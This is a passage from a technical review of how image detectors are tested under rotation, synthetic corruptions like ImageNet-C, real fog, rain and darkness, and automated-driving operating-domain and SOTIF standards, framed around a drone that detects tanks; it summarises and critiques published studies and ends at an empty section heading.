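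| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

Changes in light seem to degrade performance the most, but this result is hard to interpret because the researchers varied the light in a scene called "Opera" and the object's pose, size and texture on empty salt flats. No analysis can therefore separate the effect of the light from that of the scene. Most of the light settings were also strong colors, such as pure red or blue, so they provide little information about performance at noon or dusk.

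In the images for the size column, only the object's size varied, yet ResNet-50's accuracy was 35.7 percent, compared with 81.5 percent on photographs. Much of the loss in every column probably comes from the rendering or from the 3D models, whose quality varied.

The researchers found no significant relationship between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on any of these factors. With only 11 networks, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. In ImageNet-X, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well, but the images for each factor also counted toward overall accuracy.

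### Objects in unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, isolated rotation by removing the background. They rendered 51 objects upright and at random angles, then asked people and AI models to choose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50 percent. Five vision networks averaged 99.6 percent on upright objects and 67.1 percent on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9 percent on the rotated objects. Among models that also handle text, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent, GPT-4o 84.8 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5 percent. All of these models are now old. The differences between their scores again suggest that the effect of rotation depends on the model.

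The test images were harder than a random sample would have been. The researchers picked about half of the rotated images from those that another network, EfficientNet, got wrong, although it fails on only 14.5 percent of random poses. The five networks scored 80.0 percent on the poses that EfficientNet had recognized and 54.2 percent on the others. Weighted by how often each kind of pose occurs at random, these scores average about 76 percent, compared with 67 percent on the selected images.

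The gap between 80 and 54 percent is useful. All these images share the level "rotated", but one network's failures helped predict which of them the other networks would get wrong. People showed no such gap when they had unlimited time. Testers with a limited number of flights could first run a few public networks on sample images to find positions in which their own detector may also miss the vehicle.

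The effect of rotation on recognition depends strongly on the object. Ollikka and colleagues observed that people often had trouble recognizing an object when its long axis pointed at the viewer or when an identifying detail, such as a watch face, was hidden. The effect of rotation can also depend on the background, as in the experiments by Abbas and Deny.

*Objaverse* (2022), which describes a large library of 3D models, reports that the performance of CLIP networks "dramatically degrades" in unusual orientations. It compares the score from a random angle with the score when an object counts as correct if the network recognizes it from any angle. This favors the second score in the same way that choosing ObjectNet's best settings did.

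In PUG: ImageNet, turning an object left or right reduced accuracy much less than tipping it. A tank on level ground turns but seldom tips over, so its heading may matter less to the drone's detector than these experiments suggest. The drone's plan should still include heading, or at least record it, because different parts of a tank are visible from the front and the side.

Software can't yet reliably fill in the heading column of the record. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine openly available vision-language models, which could usually tell whether an object had turned between two images, averaging 84.2 percent accuracy. They did little better than guessing when asked whether it had turned by more or less than 90 degrees, scoring 37.1 percent, compared with 33.3 for guessing and 93.3 for people. On a task that required only matching a named view, such as front or left, they averaged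 49.9 percent. Commercial models scored higher but followed the same pattern. On a test range, taking the heading from a compass or GPS unit on the vehicle and saving it with every image is easier.

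## Synthetic image corruptions and whether robustness carries over

Rendering software can set an object's pose and background exactly, but it needs 3D models of the scene. Noise, blur and fog are much easier to vary, because a few lines of code can add them to any photograph. Computer vision researchers call such an alteration a *corruption* and apply it at fixed strengths, or *severities*. Corruptions are convenient test factors because testers can set and repeat them exactly. Their value for testing depends on whether a detector that is robust to one corruption is also robust to others and to real weather.

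### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known collection, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- noise: Gaussian noise (common in low light), shot noise (from the random arrival of light) and impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values)
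- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph. Some details vary at random within a severity, so each image gets its own fog pattern. Apart from light JPEG compression in the saved files, each version contains only one corruption, so researchers can't use the collection to measure interactions, such as the effect of blur in fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the aim is to measure how networks handle unfamiliar ones.

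Some corruptions are harder than others, so the scoring compares each network with the older AlexNet. If E(s,c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its *corruption error* is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the corruption errors for the 15 corruptions. Suppose a network misclassifies 30, 40, 50, 65 and 75 percent of images at the five severities of fog, and AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. The sums are 260 and 350, so the corruption error for fog is 260/350, or about 74 percent. If the other 14 corruption errors average 80 percent, the mCE is about 79.6 percent.

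A network can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on all images. The *relative* corruption error corrects for this by first subtracting each network's error rate on clean images. If that rate is 24 percent for the network and 44 percent for AlexNet, the relative corruption error for fog is (260 − 120)/(350 − 220), or 108 percent. The network makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet, but fog reduces its accuracy slightly more. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern over all 15 corruptions, with an mCE of 76.7 percent and a relative mCE of 105 percent.

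ResNet-50's corruption error also varied widely, from 57 percent for brightness to 89 percent for frosted glass blur. The average (mCE) alone therefore does not show how the model handled a particular corruption, such as fog.

### Losses in object detectors

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same corruptions to three object detection datasets. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN, with mAP on corrupted images averaged over all corruptions and severities.

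| Collection | mAP, clean | mAP, corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 0.805 | 0.486 | 60% |
| MS-COCO | 0.363 | 0.182 | 50% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.364 | 0.122 | 33% |

Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes has many small objects, which is a concern for a drone that looks for tanks 26 pixels long. But PASCAL VOC uses a more lenient overlap threshold than the other two datasets, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

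Detectors tended to do slightly better under corruptions that changed pixel values more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog and brightness change almost every pixel but leave local patterns recognizable, while impulse noise changes few pixels but breaks those patterns up. This fits the evidence that networks rely heavily on texture and other fine local detail. When the training data also included images restyled to look like paintings, which make texture a less reliable clue, Faster R-CNN kept 47 percent of its mAP on Cityscapes under corruption instead of 33 percent.

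Newer detectors still lose accuracy on corrupted images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that, for most corruptions, the mAP of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR falls steadily as severity rises. Results for open-vocabulary detectors depend on the severities considered. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) describes Grounding DINO, GLIP and YOLO-World as remarkably robust over 15 corruptions and five severities, and finds no simple relationship between model size and robustness. However, *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that YOLO-World's mAP approaches zero under severe noise or pixelation.

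### When training on one corruption fails on another

Adding corrupted images to a detector's training set usually works well for those corruptions, but Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that the benefit can be extremely narrow. They trained ResNet-50 networks to sort images into 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6 percent. Some training images had uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and others had salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

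A network trained on images with uniform noise recognized such images better than people did, but it did little better than guessing on images with salt-and-pepper noise. Training on salt-and-pepper noise helped just as little with uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Networks trained on every distortion in the experiment except one of these two reached only 11 to 14 percent accuracy on the missing noise, compared with over 70 percent for a network trained on it.

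Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that training on one corruption can worsen a model's performance on another. They explained this by the spatial frequencies each corruption affects, which they measured by subtracting clean images from their corrupted versions. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, but photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the noise mainly obscures fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies.

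A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on gradual changes in the image, which fog alters. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severities. AutoAugment is a varied mixture of image alterations. The researchers had removed brightness and contrast changes from it.

| | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise added | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
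| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 78 |
| Frosted glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 95 |

The trade-off also appeared on ImageNet, where noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45 to 70 percent but lowered it on fog from 57 to 47 percent. Yin and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a filter that removed fine detail from its input images, leaving only low frequencies. This had a similar effect to noise training, with the network scoring 88 percent on frosted glass blur and 82 percent on fog.

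But frequency doesn't explain everything. The researchers trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as the fog corruption, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. They suspect networks can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones, because photographs carry much of their information at low frequencies.

Broad training carried over better in their experiments than in those of Geirhos and colleagues. A network trained on the other corruptions scored 90 percent on impulse noise, compared with 54 percent after ordinary training. Its training images included two other kinds of noise, but that can't fully explain the result, since training on uniform noise had not helped with salt-and-pepper noise, which is very similar to impulse noise. The two studies also used different images and noise levels.

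### Similar and dissimilar corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how similar the training alterations were to the test corruptions. They passed clean and altered images through a network and recorded the average change in its last layer of features. Call this change f. The distance from a set of training alterations to a corruption c is

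distance = smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over the training alterations a

Distance is measured from a corruption to the nearest training alteration only, because a network can learn from examples that are rare in its training set. The study trained networks with 512 combinations of alterations, and the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. Some similarities were not obvious. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image prepared a network for motion blur.

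They then created ten new corruptions, including sparkles and a checkerboard pattern, that were far from those in ImageNet-C by a related measure. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training had an error rate of roughly 58 percent on both sets. A method that adds noise in square patches cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new set. DeepAugment with AugMix, a much broader combination of methods, kept more of its advantage, cutting the error by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and 9.4 points on the new set. Robustness therefore carries over to some extent, but a score on familiar corruptions can greatly overstate how robust a network is.

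In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared corruptions with unaltered photographs from new sources. Accurate networks tend to score well on every test, so they calculated *effective robustness*, which is a network's accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. If networks with 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet usually score 68 percent on a new collection, one of them that scores 70 percent has an effective robustness of 2 points.

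Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks. Among those with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly gathered version of the ImageNet test set, so the first would explain about 6 percent of the variance in the second. However, ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so this result is weak evidence about fog or snow. Some individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped with several kinds of natural change, and its benefits were small and inconsistent.

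These four studies are now old, and all of them tested classifiers. Bergstrom found that distortions affect detectors and classifiers in very similar ways, so their findings probably apply to detectors too.

Pretraining on a huge dataset evidently doesn't give every model the same tolerance for noise and blur. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that CLIP vision transformers tended to fall in the rankings on noisy images, compared with almost identical networks trained on labelled images. Part of the cause was the fixed constants each network uses to rescale pixel values, and CLIP became more robust when its constants were replaced with another network's. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models and found that sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the architecture.

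### Simulated fog and real fog

For a military tester, the main question is whether a corruption can stand in for real weather. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloudy pattern that ignores how far away anything is. In real fog, an object's own light fades with distance and scattered daylight replaces it. The Koschmieder model describes this for each pixel:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βR)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, R is the distance in meters, β is the fog's density, and t is the share of contrast that survives. Visibility, usually defined as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast is left, is about 3/β. With a visibility of 3 km, a tank keeps 37 percent of its contrast at 1 km and 14 percent at 2 km. Fog's effect therefore depends on range, and an overlay that treats near and far objects alike can't reproduce this. *A Causally Grounded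 Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes fog made to stress a network from fog that follows the physics of a scene.

Sakaridis and colleagues used the Koschmieder model to add fog to Cityscapes images, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. When Michaelis and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on the foggy images, it kept 83 percent of its clear-weather mAP at a visibility of about 600 meters, 69 percent at 300 meters and 51 percent at 150 meters. Interpolating between visibilities makes more sense than interpolating between "severity 3" and "severity 4", because visibility has a physical unit.

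Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated conditions with real ones in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They trained segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, on Cityscapes. They then tested each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows how closely the models' scores on the two kinds of images agreed.

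| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name does not reliably indicate which real weather it represents. The low figure for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption lightens images.

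Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from a correlation of 0.76 that corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. This seems too generous, because they correlated raw scores. A better model will usually score higher on both corrupted and bad-weather images, even if robustness to corruptions doesn't carry over to weather. Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness to avoid this problem. The 0.76 is good evidence that corruption tests can help rank models for bad weather, but weak evidence that they add much to a ranking by clear-weather scores.

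### Detectors in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

The most recent results for real weather come from Mahin, Das and colleagues in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). They trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, and tested them on ACDC. The table shows the percentage of its clear-weather mAP that one detector, YOLO11m, lost in each condition, with any gain counted as zero.

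| | Cars | Buses | Trucks | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Rain | 6 | 52 | 21 | 24 | 24 |
| Snow | 0 | 58 | 38 | 10 | 24 |
| Night | 22 | 78 | 91 | 35 | 54 |

Rain and snow look equally harmful in the last column, but rain impaired the detection of people more, while snow impaired the detection of trucks more. Some of these figures are very uncertain because the night images contained only 22 trucks and the fog images only 23 buses.

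None of the five detectors lost more than 3 percent of its average score in fog. However, the clear-weather scores came from BDD100K and the fog scores from ACDC, so the differences between them also reflect different cameras and places. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, which suggests that the foggy scenes were easier in other ways. Testing on clear images of the same ACDC streets would have separated the effect of weather from that of location.

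Results for rain vary just as much. Faster R-CNN lost 19 percent of its score in ACDC's rain. The version that Michaelis and colleagues trained on clear BDD100K images lost under 1 percent on BDD100K's rainy images, but they note that many of these showed only wet roads. Without a rate or a description, "rain" in a test report could refer to conditions like those in either dataset.

Real images of bad weather are also scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that Foggy Driving, a well-known set of real fog images, has only 101. Researchers are therefore trying to make simulations more realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusted simulated rain and snow until selected image statistics fell within the range of real photographs. The paper cautions that this checks appearance and doesn't show that a ranking of models would carry over. Mohamed and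 Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, simulated fog for cameras and laser scanners and recommend training a detector on it before training on real fog. They also found that a mixture of fog densities worked about as well with 25 percent fewer images as a single density did.

### "Degraded visibility" is several factors

The drone's detector might be required to work in "degraded visibility", which could mean haze, rain, snow, dust, darkness or a blurred lens. These affect an image differently. Haze reduces contrast, especially for distant targets. Dusk makes sensor noise more prominent. Rain can add streaks to the image and drops to the lens.

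If the detector does badly at dusk and the developer retrains it on noisy images, it may then pass at dusk but do worse in haze. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on noise reduced performance in fog. After the retraining, neither the pass at dusk nor an earlier pass in haze is enough to certify the detector for haze.

Testers should therefore treat haze, rain and light level as separate factors and record each in physical units, such as visibility in kilometers and rainfall in millimeters per hour. They also need some flights in combined conditions, such as haze at dusk, to see how the factors interact. Developers should disclose which corruptions they used in training. Testers can then keep a few corruptions unlike those secret, just as they withhold the independent test images.

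### Ranking models and finding thresholds

Corruption tests are still worth running because they require few resources and are repeatable. Testers can't control when real haze occurs, but they can add the same synthetic haze to the same images every time the developer delivers a new version.

Using the same images twice also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a detector finds the tank in 352 of 400 independent clear images, and in 320 of the same images after the tester adds haze. It misses 40 tanks it had found before and finds 8 it had missed, so detection probability falls by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7 points. With two separate sets of 400 images, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and each set would need more than twice as many images to match the precision of the paired test.

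Robustness rankings can depend on the measure. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares two CLIP networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, that had the same accuracy on clean driving images and nearly the same mean corruption error (mCE). ResNet-50 had the better relative corruption error, but ResNet-101 changed its answers less often under small disturbances. Testers should choose the measure that matters for the mission before they see the results.

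Corruptions are probably most useful for finding thresholds, since performance usually falls steadily as severity increases. Suppose that in simulated haze the drone's detector falls below its required detection probability at 2 km once a tank keeps less than 20 percent of its contrast. Solving exp(−2000β) = 0.2 gives a β of 0.0008 per meter, or a visibility of about 3.7 km. Testers can concentrate their real flights on days when visibility is a little above or below 3.7 km. If the detector fails on the clearer of those days, the simulation has left out something that affects detection.

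## Operating domains and triggering conditions in automated driving

Makers of self-driving cars already describe weather in physical units because they have to specify each car's *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions under which it is meant to drive itself. A shuttle bus's ODD might include suburban roads in dry daylight and exclude snow. The lists that engineers use to write an ODD are much longer than the drone's five factors, so automated driving is a good test of whether a longer list is enough to account for a detector's errors.

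### From "rain" to millimeters per hour

Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, set out the best-known list for the British Standards Institution (BSI), which published it as PAS 1883. It has three main groups:

- *scenery*, which is everything that stays in place, such as roads, junctions, buildings and vegetation
- *environmental conditions*, which are weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections
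- *dynamic elements*, which are the other traffic and the automated vehicle itself

Each group branches into measurable attributes. For example, environmental conditions include weather, and weather includes rainfall, which engineers must give in millimeters per hour. Rain is light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that. A trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park allowed rainfall of up to 10 mm/h, which covers light rain, moderate rain and the lower end of heavy rain.

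Engineers must also state the time and area over which they averaged the rainfall, since rain can change within seconds and over tens of meters. A gauge that averages over a minute may show 8 mm/h while the car is driving through a much heavier burst. Even an exact rate doesn't determine the size of the drops, and many small drops can affect sensors differently than fewer large ones containing the same amount of water.

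Other environmental attributes have similar scales:

| Attribute | Measure | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Snowfall | How far a person can see | Light: over 1 km; moderate: 0.5 to 1 km; heavy: under 0.5 km |
| Ambient light | Lux | Day: over 2,000; low light: 1 to 2,000; night: under 1 |
| Cloud | Oktas (eighths of the sky) | Five bands, from clear to overcast |
| Fog, dust and smoke | Distance at which 5 percent of a light beam is left | None given |

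If we count "none" as a level of rain and of snow, the bands for rain, snow, light and cloud make 360 combinations. Including the seven types of driving area, such as motorways and parking areas, raises the total to 2,520. Some combinations are impossible, such as a cloudburst under a clear sky, but the list has dozens of other attributes that would multiply the total. Khastgir gives all the attributes equal importance. This is reasonable for a checklist, but a tester who relies on sparsity of effects has to assume that a few attributes matter more than the rest.

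The international successor is ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), or ISO 34503. It keeps the three groups and adds rules for writing an ODD. An ODD can include conditions, exclude them or make one depend on another. For example, it might allow a car to drive at 70 mph on dry days but only 40 mph in rain. BSI withdrew its own list in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (2025), a guide to using the international standard.

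### Accidents without a fault

Car makers have long had a standard for faults, such as a broken wire or a software bug. But a detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part of the car works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers these cases under the name *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF.

In SOTIF, a *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in the system, either a gap in its specification or a limit on its performance, and it can go unnoticed for years. A *triggering condition* is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates the weakness and leads to hazardous behavior. That behavior causes harm only if someone is in danger at that moment and nobody regains control in time.

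Suppose a car's ODD includes clear weather, daytime and city streets. On a sunny morning, a bus pulls up ahead with a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on its side. The detector reports a pedestrian, the car brakes hard, and the car behind runs into it. The functional insufficiency is the detector's inability to tell a picture of a person from a real person. The photograph is the triggering condition, and the needless braking is the hazardous behavior.

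"Clear, daytime, urban" described that morning accurately, but it would have described a thousand mornings without the bus equally well. Domain conditions such as light and rain change every image a camera takes while they last, so they can shift the detector's average performance. The photograph appears in only a few images, but it may cause an error in nearly all of them.

The BSI list has an entry for types of road user, which would include the bus, but none for pictures on a vehicle. Engineers may add attributes, such as "advertisements that show people", but they would then also need entries for statues, shop-window mannequins and reflections in glass. They could add each entry only after someone had thought of it or had an accident involving it.

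Triggers and domain conditions also need different remedies. A company can keep its cars off the road in heavy rain, but it can hardly avoid streets with buses. Adding a second camera of the same type doesn't help either, because it has the same weakness, as the software company itemis points out in its explanation of SOTIF. A laser scanner might help, since it would measure a flat surface where the camera's detector reports a person.

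### How engineers look for triggers

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The draft version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), numbers the known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and the unknown hazardous ones Area 3. Engineers shrink Area 2 by improving the system's design or restricting its use, and Area 3 by discovering its scenarios, which then move into Area 2.

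According to Adee's thesis on modeling the causes of unsafe behavior in automated vehicles, SOTIF draws on traditional methods of safety analysis. In one of these, failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work forward from each component, asking, for example, what happens if the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there. In another, fault tree analysis, they work backward from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The 2021 draft also has guidance on a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers ask when an action such as braking would be dangerous. Other annexes cover how to list scenario factors and sample their values.

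These methods are good at tracing consequences. An engineer who starts with a false pedestrian detection will soon reach the rear-end collision. Working backward to the photograph on the bus takes imagination or experience, because the design documents don't mention advertisements and the detector's weights don't list its triggers. Companies therefore also drive long distances on public roads, run simulations and monitor cars after selling them.

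### Image properties as part of the domain

ISO 21448 applies to machine learning but is mostly about whole vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document from December 2024, deals with the AI components, including errors in their output and the data that developers use to train and test them. Looking at the data brings the question closer to the detector's actual input, because a dataset can cover every road type and weather band in the ODD and still contain no buses with people on them.

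Aviation engineers have gone further and included properties of the image in the domain itself. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) lists brightness, contrast and blur alongside temperature, wind and dust as parameters for systems with optical sensors. The team developed the approach for future guidance on certifying aircraft systems that use AI.

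Image parameters have practical advantages over weather. Fog, dusk and a dirty lens can all reduce contrast, so a limit on contrast can catch all three, and perhaps causes that nobody has listed. Software can also calculate contrast from the image, without a weather station. But brightness, contrast and blur describe only the image as a whole. A photograph of a pedestrian displayed on a bus would hardly change them.

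Kaakai and colleagues also define *novelty* data as data that lie inside the domain according to the listed parameters but would lie outside it if engineers had included at least one more. For the drone, an image of a tank under a net would be novelty data if all five factors were at levels in the test plan but the detector had not been designed to handle nets. A missing parameter can also make normal data look like outliers.

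Their worked example is a flight envelope, the range of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. A takeoff system has a specified limit of Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed during takeoff. If the designers meant to include cargo aircraft, they would discover the mistake in service and might raise the limit to Mach 0.5. This error is fairly easy to correct because speed was already a listed parameter and every aircraft measures it. With novelty data, engineers first have to work out which parameter is missing, and the definition gives them no method for this.

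### Errors on real roads

Researchers can use driving data to check how closely errors follow the lists. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to find missed cars without human labels. Tracking software follows each car from frame to frame and flags a possible miss where it predicts a car but the detector reports none. A second check compares the two views from a stereo camera, and a classifier then filters out false alarms. On labelled videos, the method's ranking of possible misses from the tracker had an average precision of 0.94 with the best detector.

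The researchers then ran the system on unlabelled recordings from Oxford, England. With the same detector, it flagged 6,272 errors in overcast weather and 5,798 in sunshine, a difference of only 8 percent, in about the same number of images. Location seemed to matter much more, as several intersections had about twice as many errors per frame as others that looked similar. The BSI list distinguishes crossroads from T-junctions and roundabouts, but it has no attribute for whatever made some intersections harder than others.

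This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers counted errors per image, so a busy intersection could have more errors because it had more cars to miss. The data for each type of weather came from only three drives. The tracker also needs at least one detection to start from, so the system can't flag a car that the detector never finds, and the weather might affect those misses more than the errors it can flag. The two checks also overlapped little. On the labelled videos, the tracker flagged 1,335 errors and the stereo check flagged 1,509, but only 493 were the same.

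Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested more directly whether named conditions can predict errors. They ran the detector YOLOv5 on images from the driving collection BDD100K and recorded whether it missed an object. They then trained several programs, called monitors, to predict these misses from eight inputs. Three were the usual labels for weather, scene and time of day. The other five measured the image's brightness, contrast, clearness and blur, much like the measures in the aviation proposal.

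The researchers trained the monitors on 6,127 images and used the training results to write an ODD. They then tested the monitors on new images, excluding the 13 percent that fell outside this ODD. For comparison, they included a monitor that flagged images at random. The table restates their results as percentages.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Flagged images that had an error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51 | 46 |
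| Naive Bayes | 39 | 47 |
| Decision tree | 47 | 48 |
| Neural network | 7 | 40 |
| Fuzzy rules (the researchers' own method) | 4 | 55 |

No trained monitor caught more errors than random flagging did. The last column is more informative, since a monitor can catch any number of errors by flagging more images. Between 40 and 47 percent of all the test images had an error, so an image that a monitor flagged was hardly more likely to have one than an image picked blindly. The fuzzy rules did slightly better, but they flagged only about 3 percent of the images, or roughly 80, and chance could explain much of their lead. (The overall share of images with errors should be identical for every monitor. It isn't, so small differences between the rows mean little.)

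Salvi and colleagues' method raised very few alarms of any kind, and it caught none of the errors they classed as hazardous, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. They are more positive about the method because it raised very few false alarms, and they suggest that there was little left to catch once they had excluded the unreliable conditions. But over 40 percent of the remaining images had errors, which makes that explanation hard to accept.

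The result concerns individual images, so weather and light may still affect average error rates. The study doesn't report those rates for each type of weather. The eight inputs also leave out how many objects an image contains and how small they are, which surely affects whether the detector misses at least one. But the study does show that someone who knew the weather, road type, time of day and general image quality would still have had little idea which images the detector got wrong.

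### Stop signs and pedestrians in simulation

Two studies from 2026 used CARLA, a driving simulator, to vary conditions one by one and in combination. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, by Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST, tested whether five detectors could recognize a stop sign from a car moving at 30 mph. To pass, their average confidence had to reach 0.75 while the car was still at least 25.55 meters from the sign, the distance it needs to stop comfortably on a dry road.

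The first 972 runs were a full factorial design, with five weather and sun settings at three levels each and four degrees of obstruction. Dense fog and a low sun were the most harmful of the weather and sun settings. The researchers also describe individual runs in which a parked ambulance hid part of the sign:

| Conditions | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day, no ambulance | Well before 25.55 m |
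| Clear day, ambulance | Under 14 m |
| Rain at night, ambulance | About 12.5 m |
| Rain by day, ambulance | 11 to 12 m |
| Cloud, rain, fog and darkness, ambulance | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance alone caused a failure in perfect weather, and adding rain, fog and darkness worsened the result by only another 1 to 3 meters. Vassilev and colleagues picked these single runs to illustrate failures, so they don't prove that obstruction generally matters more than weather. The full design has enough runs to estimate every main effect and two-way interaction, so the researchers could have used it to test this. Instead, they present graphs and heat maps and don't estimate how much of the variation each factor explains.

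An ODD can mention parked vehicles, including ambulances. But this ambulance caused a problem because of where it stood in relation to the sign and the camera, which a list of what is present in a scene doesn't capture. In another run, on a clear day with the sun high, the researchers changed the sign's color, contrast and texture. Average confidence was about 0.65 at 35 meters, fell to 0.15 at 32 meters and had recovered only to 0.40 at the stopping distance.

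Rain should probably score worse than it does in these runs. They all use the dry-road stopping distance, but by the study's own formula a car at 30 mph needs about 51 meters to stop on wet asphalt. Rain makes the sign harder to see, and it also means the car must see the sign from twice as far away. Testing the detector alone would miss the second effect.

The other study, *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), searched for failures of an automatic braking system that used YOLOv5 to detect pedestrians. An evolutionary program generated scenarios, kept those that came closest to violating a safety requirement and varied them further. The researchers discarded failures outside the intended domain, such as those in extreme fog, because they wanted to find weaknesses inside it.

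The system consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to brake. It was generally reliable with adults, but in at least one run it braked late for an adult in bright clothing. The researchers attribute such failures to poor contrast or background clutter. An operating domain that allows "pedestrians" includes both children and adults in bright clothing. In moderate fog, the system consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. With only five runs in fog for each type of pedestrian, even five misses out of five are compatible with a true miss rate of about 55 percent.

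Two of the remedies worked well. After the researchers trained the detector on 1,000 more images of children, the earlier failure scenarios no longer produced collisions in normal weather. In a separate test with the detector unchanged, they made the car brake gently at a confidence of only 30 percent and fully above 85 percent, which cut collisions with children from every run to 2 of 25. Gentle braking can work even against triggers that nobody has identified, as long as they lower the detector's confidence without eliminating it. But it would worsen the problem of the false pedestrian on the bus, since the car would brake for even weaker resemblances to a person.

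The search covered only the actors, weather and behavior that the researchers had written into the program's rules. For example, evolution can't produce a picture on a bus unless a rule allows one. Bennaceur and colleagues say they don't claim to find every failure.

### What an ODD is for

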